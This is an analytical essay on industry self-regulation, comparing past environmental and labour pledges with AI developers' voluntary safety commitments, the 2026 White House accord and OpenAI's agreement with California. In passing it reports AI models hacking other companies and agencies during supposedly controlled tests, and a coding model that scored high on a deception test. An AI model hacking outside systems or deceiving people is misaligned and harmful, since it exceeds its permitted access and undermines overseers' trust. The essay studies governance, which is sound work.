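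The 140-gram target was collective. ACEA's eleven car companies, including Volkswagen, Fiat and Renault, agreed to "make every endeavour" to contribute, but none had its own target. A maker of heavy cars could therefore leave most of the reductions to its competitors. ACEA also assumed that the promise would replace any new regulation of emissions.

The Commission replied with a recommendation, which is not binding under EU law. The *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) set an interim range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. The Commission said it intended to propose legislation if ACEA missed the 2008 target or fell too far behind, unless the causes were outside the industry's control. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises with a 2009 deadline, according to DieselNet.

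National governments supplied data on new cars, so the Commission did not have to rely on the industry's figures. But the results came out slowly. The environmental campaign group T&E complained in its briefing *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars* that the 2004 data would appear some 20 months after the end of that year.

The interim target was also too easy. It required a cut of 16 to 21 grams in the first eight years and left 25 to 30 grams for the last five. By 2003 emissions had fallen by 11.8 per cent, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005). That put them at about 164 grams, so the carmakers had met the interim target, which was supposed to give early warning of failure. But they then had to cut emissions almost twice as fast as before to reach the final target.

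The carmakers missed their target. New cars, including Japanese and Korean ones, averaged 153.5 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008, a cut of 32.5 grams instead of the promised 46. The 3.3 per cent drop from 2007 was the largest annual fall since monitoring began. The European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010), a summary of the official results, says the economic crisis may explain part of that drop. The Commission had also announced in February 2007 that it would propose a law.

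The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an industry average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target based on the weight of its cars. A company that missed its target had to pay €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. Once the rule applied in full, a manufacturer that sold a million cars and missed by five grams would owe €235 million.

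New cars met the 130-gram average in 2013, two years early. But both the pledge and the law relied on laboratory tests, and some of the improvement in those tests did not occur on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted about 9 per cent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 40 per cent more by 2015.

### Responsible Care

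The American chemical industry made a much vaguer promise. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme to improve its members' environmental and safety performance and win back public confidence. The association addressed the public more than any government, though it had also long aimed to protect its members from regulation.

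Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices rather than results. For example, one required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A board member called the association's approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

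King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database to which American factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the firms were members of Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated each facility's expected emissions given its size and type of production, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

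Members improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but this difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore truthfully report a large reduction that the programme had not caused.

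The study's data did not cover accidents, and members may have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. In later work, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme, but had fewer accidents. A company bears much of the cost of an explosion at its own plant, so it has reason to prevent one whatever its competitors do.

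### Adverse selection and free riding

Large and well-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But so were companies whose plants were dirtier than others of the same type. This is adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the participants its organizers least want. Membership is especially useful to a company whose record would otherwise attract criticism, and if nobody checks whether members clean up, the company can benefit without doing so.

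Free riding means sharing in a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose that 100 equal chemical companies share one reputation. Each can spend $10 million on cleaner plants, which improves the industry's reputation enough to earn $30 million, split evenly among all 100. A company that cleans up therefore gets back only $300,000 from its own spending. If they all did it, each would be $20 million better off, but each would do better still by letting the other 99 pay. A company with 40 per cent of the industry would get back $12 million from its own clean-up and might go ahead alone. King and Lenox suggest that a company as large as DuPont had this kind of reason to join.

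Penalties could solve both problems, but competition law often restricts the penalties that rival companies can impose on one another. The American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had help from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and the commission inspected and in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry later tightened its programme. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

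### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a voluntary programme that asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Companies were "free to renege", according to *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* in Resources, and the EPA said it would not reward participants with lighter enforcement. Releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of target.

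It is disputed how much of this the programme caused. The baseline year was three years before the launch, so the total included earlier cuts. In 1994, *Toxic Substances*, by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the 40 per cent reduction achieved by then. It found that 40 per cent of that reduction predated the programme and 26 per cent came from companies that never joined. Those two portions may overlap, so between 34 and 60 per cent of the reduction could be due to the programme. The European Environment Agency's *Environmental Agreements* (1997) called 33/50 a great success but acknowledged that, in the 1993 data, companies outside it had cut pollution at least as much as those inside.

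Economists have disagreed too. Two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and American law was already phasing them out. When Gamper-Rabindran excluded them in a 2006 study, she found little sign that the programme had reduced emissions in most industries. Xiang Bi and Madhu Khanna later examined individual facilities instead of whole companies and found that participants cut releases faster, though the effect was weaker in some tests. The programme probably reduced releases, but by much less than the headline figure.

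Researchers can debate this only because factories had to report their releases whether or not they joined. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) prefer this mandatory data because companies that disclose voluntarily tend to report what makes them look good. Publishing the data may also have put pressure on every polluter, which would help explain why non-participants cut their releases too.

### Dutch covenants

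The Dutch government gave companies a more immediate reason to take part. From 1989 it set long-term national targets for pollution, divided them among industries, and negotiated agreements, called covenants, on how to meet them. By the mid-1990s about 100 covenants were in place. The early ones were not legally binding, but many later ones were civil-law contracts that the authorities could enforce in the ordinary courts.

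The chemical industry's covenant of 1993 bound 103 companies, their trade association, three ministries and the local licensing authorities. It covered 61 pollutants, with targets for 2000 and 2010. Every four years each company had to write a plan for the next eight years. If the authorities approved the plan, it became the basis of the company's operating licence, and the company got a simpler procedure and more freedom over when to invest. Companies that had not signed, or whose plans were unsatisfactory, were licensed under the ordinary system.

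Within two years, emissions of 33 of the 61 pollutants had fallen further than past trends predicted. The European Environment Agency treats this result cautiously because it could estimate the trend only roughly and other regulations were also taking effect. Emissions of four pollutants had risen since 1992, including copper and lead released into water.

Delmas and Terlaak (2002), in *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, argue that the covenants worked partly because companies could trust the government to keep its commitments. Parliament had approved the targets, and environmental groups had less reason to challenge an agreement later because they had taken part in the process. In the United States, the EPA ran a comparable scheme, Project XL, which offered companies flexible rules if they cut pollution by more than the law required. But Congress had not given the EPA clear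 authority to relax the rules, and outsiders could sue, so companies that joined risked doing the extra work and then losing the flexibility.

The legal design was probably only part of the explanation. In *Negotiation-based Policy Instruments and Performance*, Bressers, de Bruijn and colleagues (2011) found that the attitudes of business decision-makers and attention to keeping costs down explained much of why some covenants succeeded more than others. The same contracts might work less well in a country whose companies distrust their regulators.

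### The Bangladesh Accord

Clothing brands had pledged for years to buy only from safe factories, and paid private auditors to check. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories inside.

The following month, brands including H&M and Primark signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 companies eventually joined. No government was a party, but the Accord turned a familiar kind of pledge into a contract. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. The brands had to make suppliers carry out repairs by set deadlines, stop buying from those that refused, and agree commercial terms that let suppliers afford the work.

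If a union thought a brand was breaking the contract, it could complain to a committee with equal numbers of company and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award under the New York Convention.

The unions used this procedure twice. In 2016 they brought claims at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague against two brands, whose names remained confidential. They alleged that the brands had neither made suppliers meet the repair deadlines nor helped to make the repairs affordable. The brands objected that the unions had not completed the earlier steps properly, but in September 2017 the tribunal allowed the claims to go ahead. The first brand settled in December 2017 on secret terms. The second settled in January 2018, agreeing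 to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or about $13,000 each, and $300,000 to a union fund for workers.

By the time the first Accord expired in 2018, factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards that the engineers originally found, though many were behind schedule. The contribution of the threat of arbitration is harder to determine. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies had refused to sign, partly because they feared lawsuits, and set up their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It gave unions no comparable right to bring claims, yet it reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs by the end of 2018. Both programmes published inspection results and cut off suppliers that would not make repairs, so those features may explain most of the repairs, while arbitration gave the unions a way to act against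 the brands themselves.

### What separated success from failure

| Pledge | Who measured the results | What a company risked by falling short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers, 1998 | Governments | A future law covering the whole industry | 153.5 grams instead of 140 |
| Responsible Care, 1989 | The members | Pressure from other members | No faster improvement than non-members |
| 33/50, 1991 | Companies, in reports required by law | Bad publicity | Target met early, but the cause is disputed |
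| Dutch chemical covenant, 1993 | Companies and authorities | Loss of simpler licensing, or a civil claim | 33 of 61 pollutants fell faster than before |
| Bangladesh Accord, 2013 | Independent engineers | Arbitration | About 85 per cent of hazards fixed by 2018 |

A measurable target helps only if it requires more than companies would do anyway. In 1995 German industry promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, and the government held back an energy tax in return. According to the European Environment Agency, both that promise and a 1996 revision called for smaller cuts than a parliamentary commission had forecast for industry with no new climate policy.

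The threat of regulation works best when companies believe it and can each do something to avoid it. Delmas and Terlaak point out that American agencies often cannot make a believable threat, because a new law needs the support of a Congress that may disagree with the president. The European Commission's threat was believable, but it applied to the whole industry, so a carmaker that did its full share could still face a new law because its competitors had not done theirs. The 2009 regulation removed that problem by charging each manufacturer for its own excess emissions.

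Companies that stay out of an agreement also need to bear some burden, or those that join will be at a disadvantage. American states imposed such a burden on small tobacco companies through escrow laws, and the Dutch did so through ordinary licensing. Responsible Care had no such power over the hundreds of chemical firms outside it, which benefited from any improvement in the industry's reputation without taking on the program's obligations.

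All these methods depend on information from outside the industry. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King lists impartial evaluation and pressure from regulators or campaign groups among the features of effective programmes. He and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care because American chemical plants had to publish comparable figures every year. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

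## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments to governments?

A study like King and Lenox's would be almost impossible for AI, because no law required developers to publish comparable figures when they made their first pledges to the White House in 2023. Outsiders could check only what the companies chose to publish. Judging by that record, the leading developers have done many of the easier things they promised, such as testing their models and publishing safety policies. Several have failed to keep, reinterpreted or withdrawn promises that might have delayed a product.

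### Eight commitments in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, followed in September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which describes the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

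Each company promised to attack its own models to find dangerous flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect its model weights, and reward outsiders who found vulnerabilities. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The companies also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study harms such as discrimination, and apply AI to problems like climate change and cancer. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

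The July version of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Read literally, it let a developer release a model slightly weaker than the best available one without taking on any obligations. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, copying the wording from the commitments. One indicator is whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. They searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met.

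The sixteen companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 of 30 points). Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent (four points), though it had joined the commitments only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60 per cent. The average for the security of model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

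A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A developer might have excellent defences against the theft of its model weights and keep them secret to avoid helping attackers. Other signatories had less to protect because they mostly did not train their own models. Meta also had less to protect because it had already released the weights of its main models to the public.

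A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the points came from documents that companies had written about themselves. A developer might also have tested its models and paid for bug reports without making any pledge. There is the same doubt about whether pledges changed behaviour in the American 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals, but researchers could compare its participants with other factories.

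Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments. The White House set up no way to monitor them, and the wording was often too vague to define success. For example, it didn't specify what a company must do to "empower" its safety team. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges publish a report after six months on what they did about each promise and whether they would have done it anyway.

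### The frameworks promised in Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, and explain what the company would do if a model reached a threshold. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds.

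*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR, found that twelve of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments had published a framework by December 2025. Its first edition, in August 2024, covered only three. That increase is the best evidence that the commitments changed what companies did, although eight signatories had still not published a framework ten months after the deadline.

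Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development. Cohere's framework had neither. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits it to very little.

All twelve frameworks allowed the company to revise them. This makes sense because developers are still learning which risks matter and how to measure them. But a company can use the same clause to loosen a rule that has become inconvenient, without any government's permission.

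### Late, narrow and disputed

xAI missed the Paris deadline. It published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months later. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes what happened next. (She writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and is often critical of them.) The new framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI explained that the limit did not apply because this was a coding model.

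The limit was as precise as the carmakers' 140 grams, but xAI itself decided which models the limit covered. Gallagher argues that the exception was backwards, because deception is more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Critics said OpenAI's own rules required a model with this rating to have safeguards against acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text. A judge or arbitrator could have settled the dispute if OpenAI had signed a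 contract with a government, but here OpenAI's interpretation prevailed because OpenAI controlled the release.

In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing its safety tests only weeks later. In February 2026 Google released an update to its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for a new evaluation whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then said Google had done further tests, but Google did not publish them. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would make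 Google's first answer wrong, but the timing alone does not prove it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than its competitors. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it committed to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. The company dropped that commitment in the third version of the policy, released in February 2026.

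Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The chemical companies in Responsible Care faced the same free-rider problem. A developer that pauses bears the whole burden, but the public gains little safety if another company releases a similar model a month later.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason. He said the old rule had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because admitting that a model had them could force a ruinous delay. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

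Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this in July 2024. They argued that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not accept limits on their returns. Gallagher thinks the requirements were right but failed because they applied only to Anthropic. She concludes that governments should set minimum standards for every developer.

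Karnofsky's argument is a serious one, since people tend to measure dishonestly when a rule punishes them for honest results. The East India Company, which drew up its own accounts, had a similar temptation. But Parliament could have fixed that by sending in its own accountants. Anthropic could likewise have handed the decision about thresholds to an outside body, which would have answered Karnofsky's objection but not Kaplan's.

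The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text let each company choose its thresholds. The governments at Seoul had not appointed anyone to decide between these readings.

### The White House accord

By September 2026 the pressure on developers had grown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had admitted that their models had hacked other companies and government agencies during tests that were supposed to be controlled, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

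Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg sat there next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Administration officials also helped to shape the text, but the idea and the first draft came from a company that would have to comply.

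The text runs to fewer than 400 words. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of its four commitments. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems
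- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives all these reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. The outside auditor and the board committee go beyond the 2023 commitments, but the accord is weaker in that none of its four commitments requires a company to publish anything.

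More than thirty people sat at the White House table, but only six executives signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended without signing, although their companies had joined the 2023 and 2024 commitments. Microsoft trains its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

The accord contains no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

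### A task force and its deadlines

Trump put four officials in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and helps run a working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should deal with AI. The officials commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss any new laws or rules.

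Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, is building a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force's leaders told companies that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but did not say what would happen to a company that was late.

On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and agreed on the first dates:

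| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap with dates for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to review its compliance |

These dates improve the accord, because anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has announced a roadmap. But the companies have promised to hire auditors and have not promised to finish an audit. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors' work has no deadline and that the pledges remain voluntary. The last deadline is even weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to hold the board review by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem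 Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The parties have also not announced who qualifies as an independent auditor, what access to models the auditor will get, or who will read the results. Each company writes its own "minimum internal standards," so an auditor may end up checking only whether a developer has followed an easy rule. Auditors can also miss violations, as Facebook's outside assessor did.

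The board committee has a similar weakness because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace its directors, as the majority shareholders did in one of the CFIUS cases.

### The accord and the six tests

| Test | Result for the accord |
|---|---|
| Is the duty precise? | Partly. The December dates are clear, but "robust" controls and "minimum" standards could mean almost anything. |
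| Who can bring a claim? | Nobody has a stated right to bring one. |
| Before which forum? | None. The task force follows the companies' progress but is not a court or tribunal. |
| For what remedy? | None stated. |
| With what information? | Auditors report to the company's own board. The government's incident-reporting system is still under construction. |
| How easily can a party leave or change the terms? | Very easily. A company that withdrew would face no stated notice period or penalty. |

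The accord therefore has almost no legal force of its own. Companies might still follow it if they expected to lose something by ignoring it. According to AFP, the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish companies that fail to comply, but also said that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" when demands for regulation are growing.

How much a company has to fear from breaking a voluntary commitment depends largely on whether it believes a law would follow. The European Commission openly threatened the carmakers with legislation, but the accord's last paragraph contains only the remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Trump also promised, on the day he signed it, that he would "never stifle" the technology's growth. A developer has good reason to doubt that this president would punish it with regulation, though a later Congress or president might.

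Enforcement agencies do not add much to the threat. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misuse AI. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which had fined Facebook. Private lawsuits may worry companies more. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic warned prospective investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Those claims concern harm that models have done, so they give companies a reason to prevent incidents whether or not they have signed a commitment.

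Companies will probably keep the parts of their commitments where they expect to lose more from a breach than they would gain. Hiring an auditor costs little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and failing to hire one would be embarrassing and easy to spot. Delaying a valuable model because the auditor objects would cost far more, and outsiders might never learn of the objection.

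### The case for voluntary commitments

The executives signed the accord about a week after Zuckerberg and Johnson discussed the idea at dinner, and they added dates nine weeks later. Legislatures rarely act that fast. Congress had reached an impasse on AI, and Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House task force report. If a danger is growing month by month, a weak promise made now may prevent more harm than a strong law passed in three years.

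Voluntary commitments are also flexible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such commitments let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk, and use the same approach in many countries. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. A statute from early 2023 might have required tests that were useless two years later. Gallagher concedes that officials should probably not write the technical details, but she points out that companies have used their freedom to write lenient ones.

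The best evidence for the defence is that California, New York and the European Union have all drawn on the safety frameworks that companies published voluntarily in setting rules for developers. Before Anthropic published its policy in 2023, legislators had no working example of a framework with capability thresholds. The accord could help in the same way if several companies hire auditors, learn what access an auditor needs, and share the results with whoever writes the next law.

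A pledge can also delay legislation by making it seem unnecessary, as German industry's 1995 climate promise delayed an energy tax. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Whether the accord has this effect depends partly on what the companies disclose in early 2027. Legislators could ask each signatory for the auditor's terms of engagement, the internal standards it adopted and the date of its board review, all of which a company that had kept its word could easily provide.

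## Which agreements with AI developers can be enforced now?

A court in San Francisco could enforce a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, but no court could enforce the White House accord of September 2026 as it stands. California and the European Union also have laws that can require developers to follow safety policies they wrote themselves. Agreements to let governments test new models are much weaker, and the US government showed in September 2026 that it could interrupt Britain's testing.

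### OpenAI's bargain with California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. It added a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and to end the nonprofit's control over it.

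State attorneys general supervise charities, so Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware could have asked a court to block OpenAI's restructuring plan. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit might have delayed the restructuring, and if it was not complete by the end of 2025, a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank could have shrunk from $40 billion to as little as $20 billion. Under pressure from both officials, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. It signed the memorandum with Bonta's office on 27 October and completed the restructuring the next day.

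The memorandum, which the California Department of Justice (2025) has published in full, reads like a contract despite its title. Its signatories confirmed that they had authority to bind their parties. Clause 24 sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and under clause 27 neither side can terminate without the other's written consent. In return, Bonta agreed in clause 22 not to object to the restructuring. The words "It is therefore agreed" introduce even the clauses that the memorandum calls "Representations", though OpenAI might argue from that label that some of them only describe its plans.

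| Clause | What OpenAI agreed | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To keep both headquarters in California | Qualified by the directors' duties under Delaware law |
| 2 | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors | Firm, but only while the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares |
| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Firm, and written into the company's certificate of incorporation |
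| 9–11 | A nonprofit committee can halt a model's release | Firm about the power, with no duty to use it |
| 12 | To reduce risks to teenagers and others | No standard or target |
| 17 | The company reports publicly on its mission every year | Firm on timing, vague on content |
| 18 | Regular meetings with the attorney general's office | Firm on frequency |
| 19 | 21 days' notice of major corporate changes | Firm, but gives no veto |

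Clause 8 is stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance the public benefit against shareholders' profits. The clause requires OpenAI's directors to ignore profit altogether on safety and security issues. It covers everything the safety committee decides but does not otherwise define a safety issue. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, regrets that the rule does not explicitly extend to lobbying. A breach would also be hard to prove. A director who approved a risky model for the revenue could say that its benefits to humanity justified the risk, so the group wants the committee to record its reasons at the time.

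### The safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board. The White House accord gives its board committees no stated power to halt a release.

The committee's exact powers are less clear. Clause 9 bases them on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published when the restructuring closed, and gives the committee an approval right "consistent with current practice". Clause 11 lets the nonprofit change the committee's authority if it tells the attorney general in advance. The memorandum does not guarantee the committee any staff, and part-time directors will struggle to check the work of thousands of employees.

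The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour speed. Not For Private Gain reports that the nonprofit received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The nonprofit could therefore lose a great deal of money if the committee delays an important model. The attorneys general could in principle sue if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, because the nonprofit's directors owe a legal duty to its mission.

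### What the attorney general gets to see

Clause 18 requires senior company executives to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee to be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations. Clause 19 requires notice of a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's rights or a move out of California. Clause 20 lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review such a change. A notice that leaves out material facts does not start the 21-day period.

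Three weeks is long enough to ask a judge for a temporary order. But clause 19 does not cover model releases, and OpenAI could release several models between quarterly meetings. A judge can more easily stop a merger before it closes than undo the harm from a model that millions of people already use.

One clause lets OpenAI's directors move the company out of California if their duties require it, provided that they give notice. Bonta overstated this clause in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), where he said he had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California".

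### What would happen after a breach

The memorandum specifies no penalty. A court could award damages, though the harm from a missing public report would be hard to value, or it could order OpenAI to comply with a clause. If OpenAI ignored that order, the judge could punish it for contempt. A consent decree, like the ones in the tobacco settlement, would have let Bonta seek contempt for a breach without first having to win such an order.

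Only the nonprofit and the attorney general are parties to the agreement, so a judge would probably direct an order at the nonprofit, which would have to use its control over the company to carry it out. Members of the public have no stated right to sue, so enforcement depends on whether this attorney general and his successors are willing to spend money and risk political support.

Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him all the material facts. If it had hidden something important, he could try to challenge the restructuring now. But a judge would hesitate to take apart a company that was worth about $500 billion when the deal closed and has since taken more investors' money. California lost much of its bargaining power once OpenAI had restructured, much as oil companies lost theirs once they had built their wells.

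### Delaware's conditions and the first year

Jennings, whose review had begun in October 2024, obtained nearly the same commitments. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. She then issued a "Statement of No Objection" conditional on those commitments. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case all of humanity, which gives her authority to sue over the directors' duties regardless of the documents' terms. She told the *Financial Times* that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

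Both states gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, accepts that this met the minimum but objects that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. California's clause says that a "current" director will serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano's appointment would not satisfy it if "current" meant someone already on the board in 2025. But Delaware's version just requires two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board, and even the critics do not argue that the appointment fell short.

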